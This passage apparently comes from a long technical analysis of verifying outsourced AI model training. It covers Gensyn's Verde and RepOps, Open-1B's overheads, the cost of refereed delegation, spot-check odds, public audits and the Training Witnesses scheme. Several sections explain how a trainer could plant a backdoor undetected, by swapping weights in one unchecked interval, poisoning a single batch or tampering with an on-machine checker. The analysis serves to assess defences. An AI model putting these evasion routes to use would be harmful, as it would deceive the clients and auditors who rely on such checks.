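The overhead doesn't always shrink as models grow. The 8-billion-parameter Llama had a higher overhead than the smaller Llama, even during inference. Arun and colleagues don't explain this, and they tested the two models on different versions of the A100, so it's hard to predict the overhead for a model they didn't test.

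### Why small matrices suffer most

RepOps computes each entry of a matrix product with one unbroken sum, so it can spread the work across a GPU only by giving different entries to different processors. Suppose a kernel divides the output into tiles of 64 by 64 entries. An RTX 3090 has 82 multiprocessors, each of which can work on at least one tile at a time:

| Size of the square output | Tiles | Multiprocessors with work to do |
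|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | at most 16 of 82 |
| 1,024 | 256 | all 82 |
| 4,096 | 4,096 | all 82 |

An ordinary library can use split-K to assign part of each sum to multiprocessors that would otherwise be idle, but RepOps would have to split the sums the same way on every chip.

Smaller tiles would also create more pieces of work to share out, but they waste memory bandwidth. At each step of the inner loop, a 64 by 64 tile loads 128 numbers and does 4,096 multiplications, or 32 per number loaded. A 16 by 16 tile loads 32 numbers and does 256 multiplications, or only eight per number loaded.

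Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 200 percent for matrices of size 256. Their figures for large matrices disagree. They give the overhead above size 1,024 as less than 30 percent in the introduction and 30 to 60 percent in the description of the method. In the benchmark section, they report about 35 percent on the T4 and 60 to 70 percent on the RTX 3090. I would trust the benchmark figures most because they are for specific cards, and both are above 30 percent.

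These results are also for tuned kernels, since the benchmark tried many settings for each card and matrix size and kept the fastest. Low overhead on matrix products does not guarantee low overhead in training. The T4 had the lower overhead of the two cards in this test but the highest of all the cards in training.

### Open-1B against compiled PyTorch

The 2026 measurements are closer to the choice a client faces. Donaghy and colleagues implemented the same model, recipe and data stream in ordinary PyTorch, using BF16 and a compiler that merges small operations to access memory less often. They compared this with two versions of their own software, a BF16 version and the int8 version that trained Open-1B. Each test ran for 30 steps with the same batch size and without computing hashes.

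They report speed partly as *model FLOPs utilization* (MFU), the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into useful model computation. They set the peak at 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100:

| Machines, with 8 GPUs each | PyTorch BF16, tokens per second (MFU) | Reproducible BF16 | Reproducible int8 | PyTorch's lead over int8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 (40.5%) | 23,600 (3.3%) | 42,100 (5.9%) | 6.8 times |
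| 2 | 534,000 (37.5%) | 46,800 (3.3%) | 82,700 (5.8%) | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 (32.4%) | 91,800 (3.2%) | 159,700 (5.6%) | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 (26.6%) | 129,100 (3.0%) | 217,500 (5.1%) | 5.2 times |

On one machine, PyTorch was 12.2 times as fast as the reproducible BF16 kernels. This is the fairest measure of how much reproducibility slows computation, because PyTorch and the kernels use the same number format. The int8 figure of 6.8 combines a slowdown from reproducible kernels with a speedup from less precise arithmetic.

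The baseline got much faster between 2025 and 2026, while RepOps did not get worse. In 2025 both RepOps and the baseline worked in FP32, which PyTorch by default multiplies on a GPU's ordinary cores, so neither used tensor cores. The 2026 baseline does use them, and on an H100 they can do BF16 arithmetic about 15 times as fast as the ordinary cores do FP32. Compilation makes the baseline faster still.

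Further tuning probably won't make the reproducible BF16 kernels much faster unless Gensyn finds a reproducible way to use tensor cores for BF16. An H100's ordinary cores peak at about 67 trillion FP32 operations per second, which is 6.7 percent of the peak used in the MFU calculation, so a kernel confined to those cores can't exceed 6.7 percent MFU. Multiplying and adding in separate instructions, as Open-1B's RepOps build does, halves that limit to about 3.4 percent. The measured MFU is already 3.3 percent.

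### Why the gap narrows on six machines

PyTorch's lead over int8 shrinks from 6.8 times on one machine to 5.2 times on six, mostly because the network is slow. The lead may not shrink as much on large clusters with faster networks.

PyTorch takes 16.4 seconds to run a step of 4.7 million tokens on one machine. On six machines with no network delays, it would take 2.7 seconds, but it actually takes 4.2. The int8 version takes 112 seconds on one machine and would take 18.7 on six, but it actually takes 21.7. The delays add twice as much time to the int8 step as to PyTorch's, but they are a much smaller share of the int8 step's total time. On a cluster with better connections, PyTorch's lead would grow, probably back toward the 6.8-fold difference on one machine.

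### What hashing adds

The table above leaves out the hashing that Open-1B needed so that auditors could check each step. Donaghy and colleagues measured about 6 seconds of hashing per step on every cluster size. Because the rest of the step gets shorter as the cluster grows, hashing's share of the total rises from 4.9 percent on one machine to 9.3 percent on two, 16.7 percent on four and 21.4 percent on six.

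Hashing took 21.4 percent of the total time, which made each step about 28 percent longer and cut speed from 217,400 tokens per second to 169,400. Over 80,957 steps, hashing took about 5.6 of the run's 27.8 days. The MFU of around 5 percent that Donaghy and colleagues give for the run therefore excludes hashing. With hashing included, it is about 4 percent.

Training Open-1B with hashing took 6.7 times as long as it would have with PyTorch on the same six machines. At its measured speed, PyTorch would have processed the 400 billion tokens in about four days.

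### The cost in quality

Reproducible BF16 was so slow that Gensyn trained in int8 instead, which made the model worse. After 400 billion tokens, Donaghy and colleagues found that Open-1B's training loss was about 0.2 nats higher than that of the PyTorch run in BF16. This means that Open-1B assigned about 18 percent less probability to the correct next token, averaged geometrically, since e⁻⁰·² is about 0.82. Both runs used the same data in the same order, so the data can't explain the difference.

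To see how much 0.2 nats matters, we can ask how much more data would make up for it. Donaghy and colleagues fitted a curve to Open-1B's loss on text outside the training set, where T is the number of training tokens in billions:

loss ≈ 3.44 × T⁻⁰·⁰⁵

The final loss was 2.58. Lowering it to 2.38 would require multiplying T by

(2.58 / 2.38)²⁰ ≈ 5

So Open-1B would need about 2 trillion tokens instead of 400 billion. This estimate is rough because it extends the curve far beyond the data, and a small change in the exponent changes the answer a lot. Still, it suggests that int8's speed may not justify the extra tokens. Int8 was 1.7 times as fast as reproducible BF16 on six machines, but if BF16 reaches the same loss with a fifth of the tokens, or even half, a client who cares about quality should accept the slower kernels. Reproducible BF16 should learn about as well as PyTorch in BF16, because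 the two differ mainly in rounding, but nobody has published a full training run with it.

Open-1B's benchmark scores are weaker evidence about the drawbacks of reproducibility. Donaghy and colleagues compare it with OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI that trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. OLMo would be expected to know more facts whatever kernels it used. It averages 31.9 on ten benchmarks, compared with 25.4 for Open-1B, and scores 50.1 on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 30.0.

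Some of the scores are also hard to interpret. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, the models score 25.9 and 26.9, while guessing would give 25. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Open-1B scores 36.2 and OLMo scores 26.1, but OLMo's score is so close to guessing that the format of the questions may explain it.

Open-1B's shortage of training data is partly due to the overhead of reproducibility. Training took 27.8 days, in which PyTorch could have processed about 2.7 trillion tokens on the same machines. Donaghy and colleagues say they stopped at 400 billion because of this overhead and limited resources.

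### A budget for the whole job

We can now estimate what refereed delegation costs in total. Take one ordinary training run, on the same hardware but without any checking, as the unit. Then

total = k × r × (1 + h + d)

where

- *k* is the number of trainers,
- *r* is the slowdown from reproducible software, so an overhead of 67 percent gives 1.67,
- *h* is the time spent on hashing, as a share of the reproducible run without it,
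- *d* is the share of the run that each trainer repeats in a dispute.

The formula leaves out the referee, whose work on one operator is negligible by comparison.

For the 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, *r* is 1.67. A trainer who saves 20 checkpoints repeats at most 1/19 of the run in a dispute, so *d* is 0.053. Hashing adds almost nothing. Arun and colleagues measured about 2.5 seconds to hash the weights and Adam state of this model, or 50 seconds for all 20 checkpoints. (Verde's full commitment also covers the tensors inside a step, and nobody has published timings for that. But in a run as long as Open-1B's, even if it took ten times as long as the step itself, doing it 20 times would add only a quarter of a percent.) With two trainers, the total is

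2 × 1.67 × 1.053 ≈ 3.5

For Open-1B on six machines, *r* is 5.22 and *h* is 0.28. A dispute would repeat at most 99 steps, so *d* is close to zero. Two copies would therefore cost

2 × 5.22 × 1.28 ≈ 13.4

The same calculation for other cases gives:

| Two trainers, with a dispute | *r* | *h* | *d* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B on an A100 | 1.67 | 0 | 0.053 | 3.5 |
| Llama 8B on an A100, LoRA | 2.26 | 0 | 0.053 | 4.8 |
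| DistilBERT on an A100 | 4.12 | 0 | 0.053 | 8.7 |
| Llama 1B on a T4 | 4.74 | 0 | 0.053 | 10.0 |
| Open-1B, hashing every step | 5.22 | 0.28 | 0 | 13.4 |
| Open-1B, hashing 20 checkpoints | 5.22 | 0 | 0.053 | 11.0 |
| Reproducible BF16 on six machines, hashing 20 checkpoints | 8.80 | 0 | 0.053 | 18.5 |

Arun and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the total would stay within an order of magnitude of the plain run. With two trainers, this is true of everything they measured, although the T4 is just under the limit at 9.98 times the plain run. With three trainers, it fails for DistilBERT and on the T4. It also fails for Open-1B with two trainers, even without hashing or disputes, because 2 × 5.22 is 10.44.

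The claim was therefore right for the paper's baseline. But few clients with modern GPUs would train a language model in FP32 on the GPU's ordinary cores, so comparing against that baseline understates the overhead of refereed delegation for most clients.

Even 13 times the original computation is far less than cryptographic proofs require, which Arun and colleagues estimate at 10,000 times or more. But it is much more than two trainers with the same model of GPU would need. Their total would be about 2.1 times the original computation, including a dispute, if Megatron Core's deterministic mode really adds only 2 percent.

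The client's waiting time increases less than the total computation because the trainers can work in parallel. A client who hired two trainers for Open-1B would pay for the equivalent of about 13 ordinary runs but wait 6.7 times as long as for one.

The table lists two ways of hashing Open-1B, and the better choice depends on the purpose. Hashing every step adds 28 percent to every run and saves each trainer about 5 percent when there is a dispute. This isn't worthwhile for refereed delegation alone, but Open-1B needed the extra hashes for its auditors.

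### Which costs can come down

Hashing is the easiest overhead to reduce. Open-1B's software copies the data from the GPUs to each machine's CPUs and hashes it there. Donaghy and colleagues plan to hash on the GPUs instead, which they expect to remove nearly all of the 6 seconds, but they haven't published a test of this.

The machines could also split the hashing. Each of the six holds a complete copy of the weights and optimizer state and hashes all of it, so the time doesn't fall as the cluster grows. If each machine hashed a sixth, hashing would take only about one second per step. But it would then be impossible to compare six hashes of the same data, which can reveal a memory error on one machine.

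Larger batches help as well, because the cluster hashes its state and combines gradients across machines only once per step. Open-1B doubled its batch for the last tenth of the training data, and the typical step went from 28.0 seconds to 47.1, less than twice as long. If *w* is the time for the original batch and *c* is the fixed time per step, then

w + c = 28.0

2w + c = 47.1

which gives *w* = 19.1 and *c* = 8.9 seconds. This agrees well with the direct measurements of about 6 seconds for hashing and 2.6 for the exchange between machines. With the larger batch, the cluster processed about 19 percent more tokens per second. Batch size affects how well a model learns, though, so the client can't raise it freely.

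Most of the time goes to work other than hashing, which Donaghy and colleagues call the largest target for improvement. It may be the largest easy one. Without the fixed overhead, a step would still take 19.1 seconds, compared with 4.2 for PyTorch. Two copies would then use as much compute as 9.2 ordinary runs, just under the limit of ten. Any further savings would have to come from the kernels.

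The int8 kernels probably have more room for improvement than the BF16 ones. An H100's tensor cores can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ int8 operations per second, and Open-1B used around 3 percent of that. The output layer is one likely reason, because it stayed in BF16 and does about a fifth of the model's multiplications, counting its backward pass. On one machine, a step took 200 seconds with everything in BF16 and 112 seconds in the int8 version. If the output layer ran at average speed in the all-BF16 version, it took about 39 seconds per step in both. Moving it to int8 could save much of that time, but it might make the model worse.

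Gensyn has reported one speedup for its reproducible kernels. According to Gensyn's patch notes for REE version 0.2.0, from April 2026, the overhead of reproducible mode fell by a factor of three. This is weaker evidence than it sounds:

- The notes don't say what the overhead was before or what baseline they used.
- The same release cut the overhead of the ordinary modes by a factor of 1.5 to 2, so part of the gain must have come from software that all modes share.
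- REE only runs trained models.
- Donaghy and colleagues published their measurements five months later, so Open-1B may already have benefited from any improvements that apply to training.

Gensyn's documentation lists further speedups for versions 0.6.0 to 0.8.0 but gives no figures. Some apply to generating text one token at a time, which is not part of a training run like Open-1B's.

Better scheduling can also recover some of the time that a kernel loses to a fixed order of addition. *DASH* (2026) reports that making FlashAttention-3's backward pass deterministic can reduce its speed by up to 37.9 percent. Much of this loss is waiting time. Suppose four processors all start with their contributions to query block 0. Only one can add to the block's total at a time, so the other three wait. If each starts with a different block and then moves on to the next, all four can work at once, and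 the order of addition for each block is still fixed. With schedules designed to avoid such waiting, *DASH* made the deterministic backward pass up to 1.28 times as fast on Nvidia H800 GPUs. If both maximum figures applied to the same case, the remaining loss would be about 20 percent.

*CertiSum* offers the best evidence that reproducible training can use tensor cores without becoming several times slower. It lets them multiply 4-bit numbers at full speed, then checks whether rounding could have affected each result. That depends on the scales of the numbers, the length of the sum and the order in which the chip adds. If the check shows that a result is exact, any other chip must produce the same result. Only the remaining results are recomputed, using a slower exact method. *CertiSum* reports low overhead and identical training on AMD's MI350X and Nvidia's GB200. The check works because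 products of 4-bit numbers have few digits, so their sums often need no rounding. BF16 products have many more digits, so far fewer of their sums would pass.

Even if reproducible kernels became as fast as ordinary ones, refereed delegation would still require at least two full training runs. A client who wants to pay for less has to give up having every step done twice.

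## Checking only part of a run

A client can avoid most of the second run by hiring one trainer to do the whole job and a verifier to repeat a small, random part of it. Gensyn proposes this as an extension of Verde and calls it partial re-execution:

1. The trainer carries out the whole run, saves checkpoints at regular intervals and commits to them.
2. A blockchain then picks one interval at random.
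3. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of that interval, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the trainer's commitment.
4. If the two differ, the parties search for the first operator on which they disagree, and the referee rules on it as in any other Verde dispute.

The interval to check has to be chosen at random after the trainer has made its commitments, using a source of randomness the trainer can't influence. A trainer who knew the interval in advance could compute it honestly and fake the rest.

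Open-1B's 80,957 steps make about 810 intervals of 100 steps. Replaying ten of them takes 1.2 percent of the run, so the total for Open-1B would fall from about 13.4 ordinary runs to 6.8. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama on an A100, it would fall from 3.5 to 1.7. The remaining overhead comes mostly from reproducible kernels, which are slower than ordinary ones. The trainer still needs them if the verifier has a different chip.

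With two full runs and one honest trainer, the client always ends up with the correct model. A client with only one full run has less certainty and, if a check fails, is left with a wrong model and no replacement. If the trainer went wrong at step 50,000, somebody has to check that the earlier part is sound and then redo the last 38 percent of the training.

### The chance of detection and the penalty

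Suppose the run has M intervals, one of them is false, and the verifier replays s different ones. The chance that every pick misses the false interval is

(M − 1)/M × (M − 2)/(M − 1) × ... × (M − s)/(M − s + 1) = (M − s)/M

because each numerator cancels the next denominator. The chance of detection is therefore s/M, which is simply the share of the run that the verifier replays. For ten intervals out of 810, it is 1/81, or about 1.2 percent.

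With odds like these, the scheme depends on the penalty. Let *p* be the chance of detection, G what the trainer gains by cheating undetected, and L what it loses if caught, both compared with doing the job honestly. Cheating pays on average if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L. To deter it, the client needs

L > G × (1 − p)/p

With p = 1/81, the penalty must exceed 80 times the gain. More checking brings it down:

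| Intervals replayed | Chance of catching one false interval | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 809 times the gain |
| 10 | 1.2% | 80 times |
| 81 | 10% | 9 times |
| 405 | 50% | the gain itself |
| 770 | 95% | a twentieth of the gain |

A client that wants a 95 percent chance of catching a single false interval has to pay for 95 percent of a second run, so checking only part of the run saves little money.

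These numbers are less worrying if the trainer only wants to save work, because a deposit worth a tenth of the computing bill is enough to deter skipping any number of intervals. Skipping one interval saves 1/810 of the bill, so a penalty of 80 times that saving is about a tenth of the bill. Skipping more intervals saves more, but it also raises the chance of detection enough that a smaller penalty suffices. A trainer who skipped 81 intervals would save a tenth of the bill and face a 65 percent chance of detection, so a penalty of about a twentieth of the bill would be enough.

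The value of a backdoor, by contrast, does not depend on the cost of the computation. Gensyn wants the penalty to far exceed the reward for completing the task, but a backdoor in a widely used model could be worth much more than that reward. If it were worth $100,000 to the trainer, the penalty would have to be over $8 million to deter cheating, and the client would need a way to collect it. The calculation also assumes that the trainer cares about the average financial outcome, and that the verifier actually does the replay and does not collude with the trainer.

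### Why one false interval is enough

A trainer can do a lot of harm by cheating in only one interval out of 810.

Every replay starts from the trainer's own checkpoint. Suppose the trainer follows the recipe up to step 49,900, but at step 50,000 commits to the weights of a different model, which it has trained elsewhere to contain a backdoor. It then follows the recipe again from those weights. A verifier who picks the next interval loads the substituted weights, repeats 100 steps and gets exactly the trainer's result. Of the 810 intervals, only the one that ends at step 50,000 fails the check.

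A trainer would probably make the swap near the end, so that little honest training follows to weaken the backdoor. The client could always check the last interval, but the trainer could then use the one before it. Checking some intervals more often than others doesn't solve this, whatever odds are chosen. If the verifier picks ten of the 810 intervals, the average chance of being checked is 1/81, so at least one interval has a chance of 1/81 or less. A trainer who knows the odds can cheat in that interval.

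A crude swap makes the weights jump suddenly, which the client can detect by measuring the distance between neighboring checkpoints, without doing any training. *Proof-of-Learning* uses this idea by prioritizing the intervals with the largest changes. That scheme has known attacks, but measuring jumps could still be a useful addition to random checks. If a trainer spread the swap over 100 intervals to keep each jump small, ten random picks would have a 73 percent chance of including at least one of them.

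Neither check helps much against a small amount of poisoned text in a single batch. The weights move about as far as they do in any other step, and the random check has its usual 1.2 percent chance of catching the poisoned step.

Checking shorter intervals improves detection of only some kinds of cheating. Replaying 1,000 separate steps takes as much computation as replaying ten intervals of 100 steps, and the chance of detecting a single false step is the same. If the trainer falsifies 100 consecutive steps within one interval, replaying separate steps raises the chance of detection from 1.2 percent to 71 percent. But the verifier needs the state just before each step it replays, so the trainer would have to save all 80,957 states. For a model like Open-1B, that would take about 1.3 petabytes, compared with 13 terabytes for a checkpoint every 100 steps.

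### The public audit of Open-1B

Anyone can check part of the Open-1B run on one machine using the published step hashes, the checkpoints saved every 100 steps and the audit tool, even though the run had no client or rival trainer. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent auditors to certify individual steps until together they have covered the whole run, much as different programmers each inspect one module of an open-source program.

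The published speeds allow an estimate of how long this takes. Without hashing, a machine with eight H100s trained on 42,100 tokens per second, or about 5,260 per GPU. At that rate, one H100 needs

4,718,592 / 5,260 ≈ 897 seconds

for a step in the main part of the run, which is about 15 minutes. A step in the last tenth of the training data has twice as many tokens and takes 30 minutes. All 400 billion tokens would take 880 days, or about 2.4 years. These figures assume that the audit tool is as fast as the training software. A laptop would need far longer.

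Most steps also take longer to audit than these figures indicate, because the auditor has to start from a saved checkpoint. Step 50,001 comes right after a checkpoint, so it takes 15 minutes. Step 50,100, the last before the next checkpoint, takes about 25 hours because the auditor must first repeat the 99 steps before it. The auditor can check those 99 steps too, because each has its own published hash.

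It therefore makes sense to hand out whole intervals. With one H100 each, 810 auditors could replay the entire run in about two days, and most would finish within one day. If the run starts from the declared initial weights and replaying each interval reproduces the next published checkpoint, the results form an unbroken chain from the recipe to the final model. If even one interval goes unchecked, the weights could have been swapped during that interval.

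Somebody would have to coordinate the audits, because if auditors picked intervals at random, about 37 percent of the intervals would still be unchecked after 810 audits, and checking every interval would take around 5,900 audits on average.

Donaghy and colleagues establish that outsiders can audit Open-1B, but not that any have. They give no count of steps that outsiders have audited and report no mismatches found by outsiders, which is unsurprising because the paper came out with the audit tool. Their claim that the single hash at the end of the run "definitively proves that the model was trained exactly as declared" is too strong, because the hash identifies the final model, and only the replays can connect that model to the recipe.

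The audit also has no rival trainer defending its own result and no referee to decide between the two. Auditors only report what they found, and because the expected hashes are public, a lazy auditor can copy them and claim a match without running anything. A reported match is therefore only as reliable as the person reporting it. A reported mismatch is easier to test, because others can replay the step where it occurred. If several people with different chips all get the same result and it differs from the published hash, the published record is probably wrong. If only the person who reported the mismatch gets a different result, the likely cause is a faulty machine or the wrong software version.

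### What a passed check means

An interval that passes shows that the declared recipe leads from one published checkpoint to the next, and if every interval passes, together they show that the recipe produced the final weights.

If a training run has been fully audited, people can answer questions about what the model was trained on by searching a public dataset. Suppose someone suspects that Open-1B scored well on a test because it had seen the questions during training. Searching the released data would settle the matter only if the run had been fully audited, because otherwise the developer could have used other data as well. The data stream also shows which documents the model never trained on, since training used only 400 billion of the roughly 450 billion tokens available.

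A passed check doesn't show that the data are good. Donaghy and colleagues write that it allows an auditor to be "absolutely certain which biases may be present," but an auditor can know which documents went in without knowing what they contain or what the model learned from them. If 300 of the dataset's 332 million documents carried the text for a backdoor, that would be fewer than one in a million, and every step would still replay perfectly.

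Gensyn describes Verde's own guarantee more carefully, comparing it to the signature on a check, which confirms who signed but not whether the account has money in it.

### Replaying steps on the trainer's own machine

The methods described so far need an outside party to repeat part of the training. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) has the trainer do this instead. A checking program runs next to the training code, records every update, and repeats about 1 percent of them, chosen at random. The state before each update is still available, so the trainer doesn't need to store a long series of checkpoints. The same GPUs run the original update and the replay, so the method doesn't need kernels that give matching results on different chips. The outside verifier receives a signed chain of records and can check it on a single processor core.

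Hashing all the weights at every update would be slow, as Open-1B's 6 seconds per step show. Liu and Sharma hash a *sketch* instead, a much smaller set of numbers that they get by multiplying each weight matrix by a few fixed vectors. Take a row with only two weights, 3 and 5, and the vector (0.6, 0.8):

3 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 5.8

Changing either weight alone changes the result, so to keep it at 5.8 a cheat must change both, for example to 7 and 2. With 20 suitable vectors, a cheat would have to change at least 21 weights in a row to keep all 20 results the same. Liu and Sharma prove that a change the sketch misses must affect many weights, which makes it easier to catch with a replay.

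The sketches also link each update to the next. Each record contains a sketch of the weights before the update and another of the weights after it, and the second must match the first sketch in the next record. A trainer therefore can't replace the weights between two updates without being detected. In a test with a 100-million-parameter model, Liu and Sharma tried to change the model's behavior on chosen text while keeping the sketch the same, but the sketch exposed every attempt they report.

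The overhead is small. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The slowdown is far smaller than Open-1B's, which was more than fivefold, but the two were measured on different hardware, and Open-1B's figure also includes the overhead of making results agree across different chips.

Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection when a trainer adds, removes or replaces enough training text to poison a model effectively. But in these tests they spread the altered text evenly over the run, so it affected many updates. If each update has a 1 percent chance of a replay, the chance of catching at least one of *k* false updates is 1 − 0.99ᵏ:

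| False updates | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |

A trainer who made the whole swap within a single update would still escape detection 99 times out of 100. The sketches don't prevent this, because the record of that update would contain a valid sketch of the substituted weights. The method greatly reduces the resources needed for random checks, but not the chance that they miss a given update.

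It also requires trust in a checking program that runs on a machine the trainer controls, whereas in Gensyn's scheme the trainer has no access to the verifier's machine. Liu and Sharma protect the program by obfuscating its code, and they assume that the trainer can't forge its behavior, extract the code or modify it without breaking the record. Their security proofs instead assume a stronger setup, such as a virtual machine that produces cryptographic proofs of its own work. They chose obfuscation because it is faster, so the low overhead applies to the version with weaker protection. A trainer with a valuable backdoor to hide would have plenty of time to attack the program on its own hardware.

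### What is in use

Gensyn already uses Verde and RepOps in Judge, its system for evaluating answers with AI models. According to Gensyn, many such evaluations rely on closed models like GPT-5, which the provider can change without notice, so nobody can reliably repeat an old judgment. Judge runs its model with reproducible kernels, so several providers can run the same evaluation and settle any disagreement through Verde.

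Judge's compiler keeps track of where each operation came from. It might turn one matrix operation in the agreed graph into a transpose, a multiplication and an addition. All three keep the number of the original operation, so the parties can trace a disagreement back to the agreed graph.

Gensyn first used Judge for a prediction market on reasoning problems. AI models bet on the answer while the system revealed the evidence piece by piece, and early correct bets paid more than late ones. Judge then used all the evidence to determine the winning answer. Repeating a single judgment adds little work, so evaluation is a much easier first use for Verde than training.

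Checking a model's output can take even fewer resources. A language model normally produces a 300-token answer in 300 sequential passes, because each token depends on those before it. A verifier who already has the answer can check every token in a single pass. Gensyn proposes this as another extension of Verde. The method doesn't work for training, because each step needs the weights from the previous step.

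Gensyn's other current tools have little to do with paid training. Its developer documentation covers REE for running trained models, communication software for AI agents, and tools for Delphi, Gensyn's prediction-market platform. The company has archived the training products from its test network, including RL Swarm, which spread reinforcement learning over many people's computers and supplied the models that placed bets in Judge's first market. According to the documentation, no official swarms are running.

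*Gensyn's Vision*, a profile by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, reports that Gensyn's test network processed more than 230,000 model trainings. It doesn't say that anyone verified them through refereed delegation, so the figure shouldn't be taken as a record of Verde's use. The profile dates the launch of Gensyn's main network to April 22, 2026, with Delphi as the first application, and lists auditable training products as a plan for the third quarter.

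Open-1B followed that quarter, but Gensyn trained it for itself rather than for a paying customer. As of early September 2026, the announcements on Gensyn's blog cover Delphi, REE and software for AI agents, and none reports a paid training run in which Verde settled a dispute.
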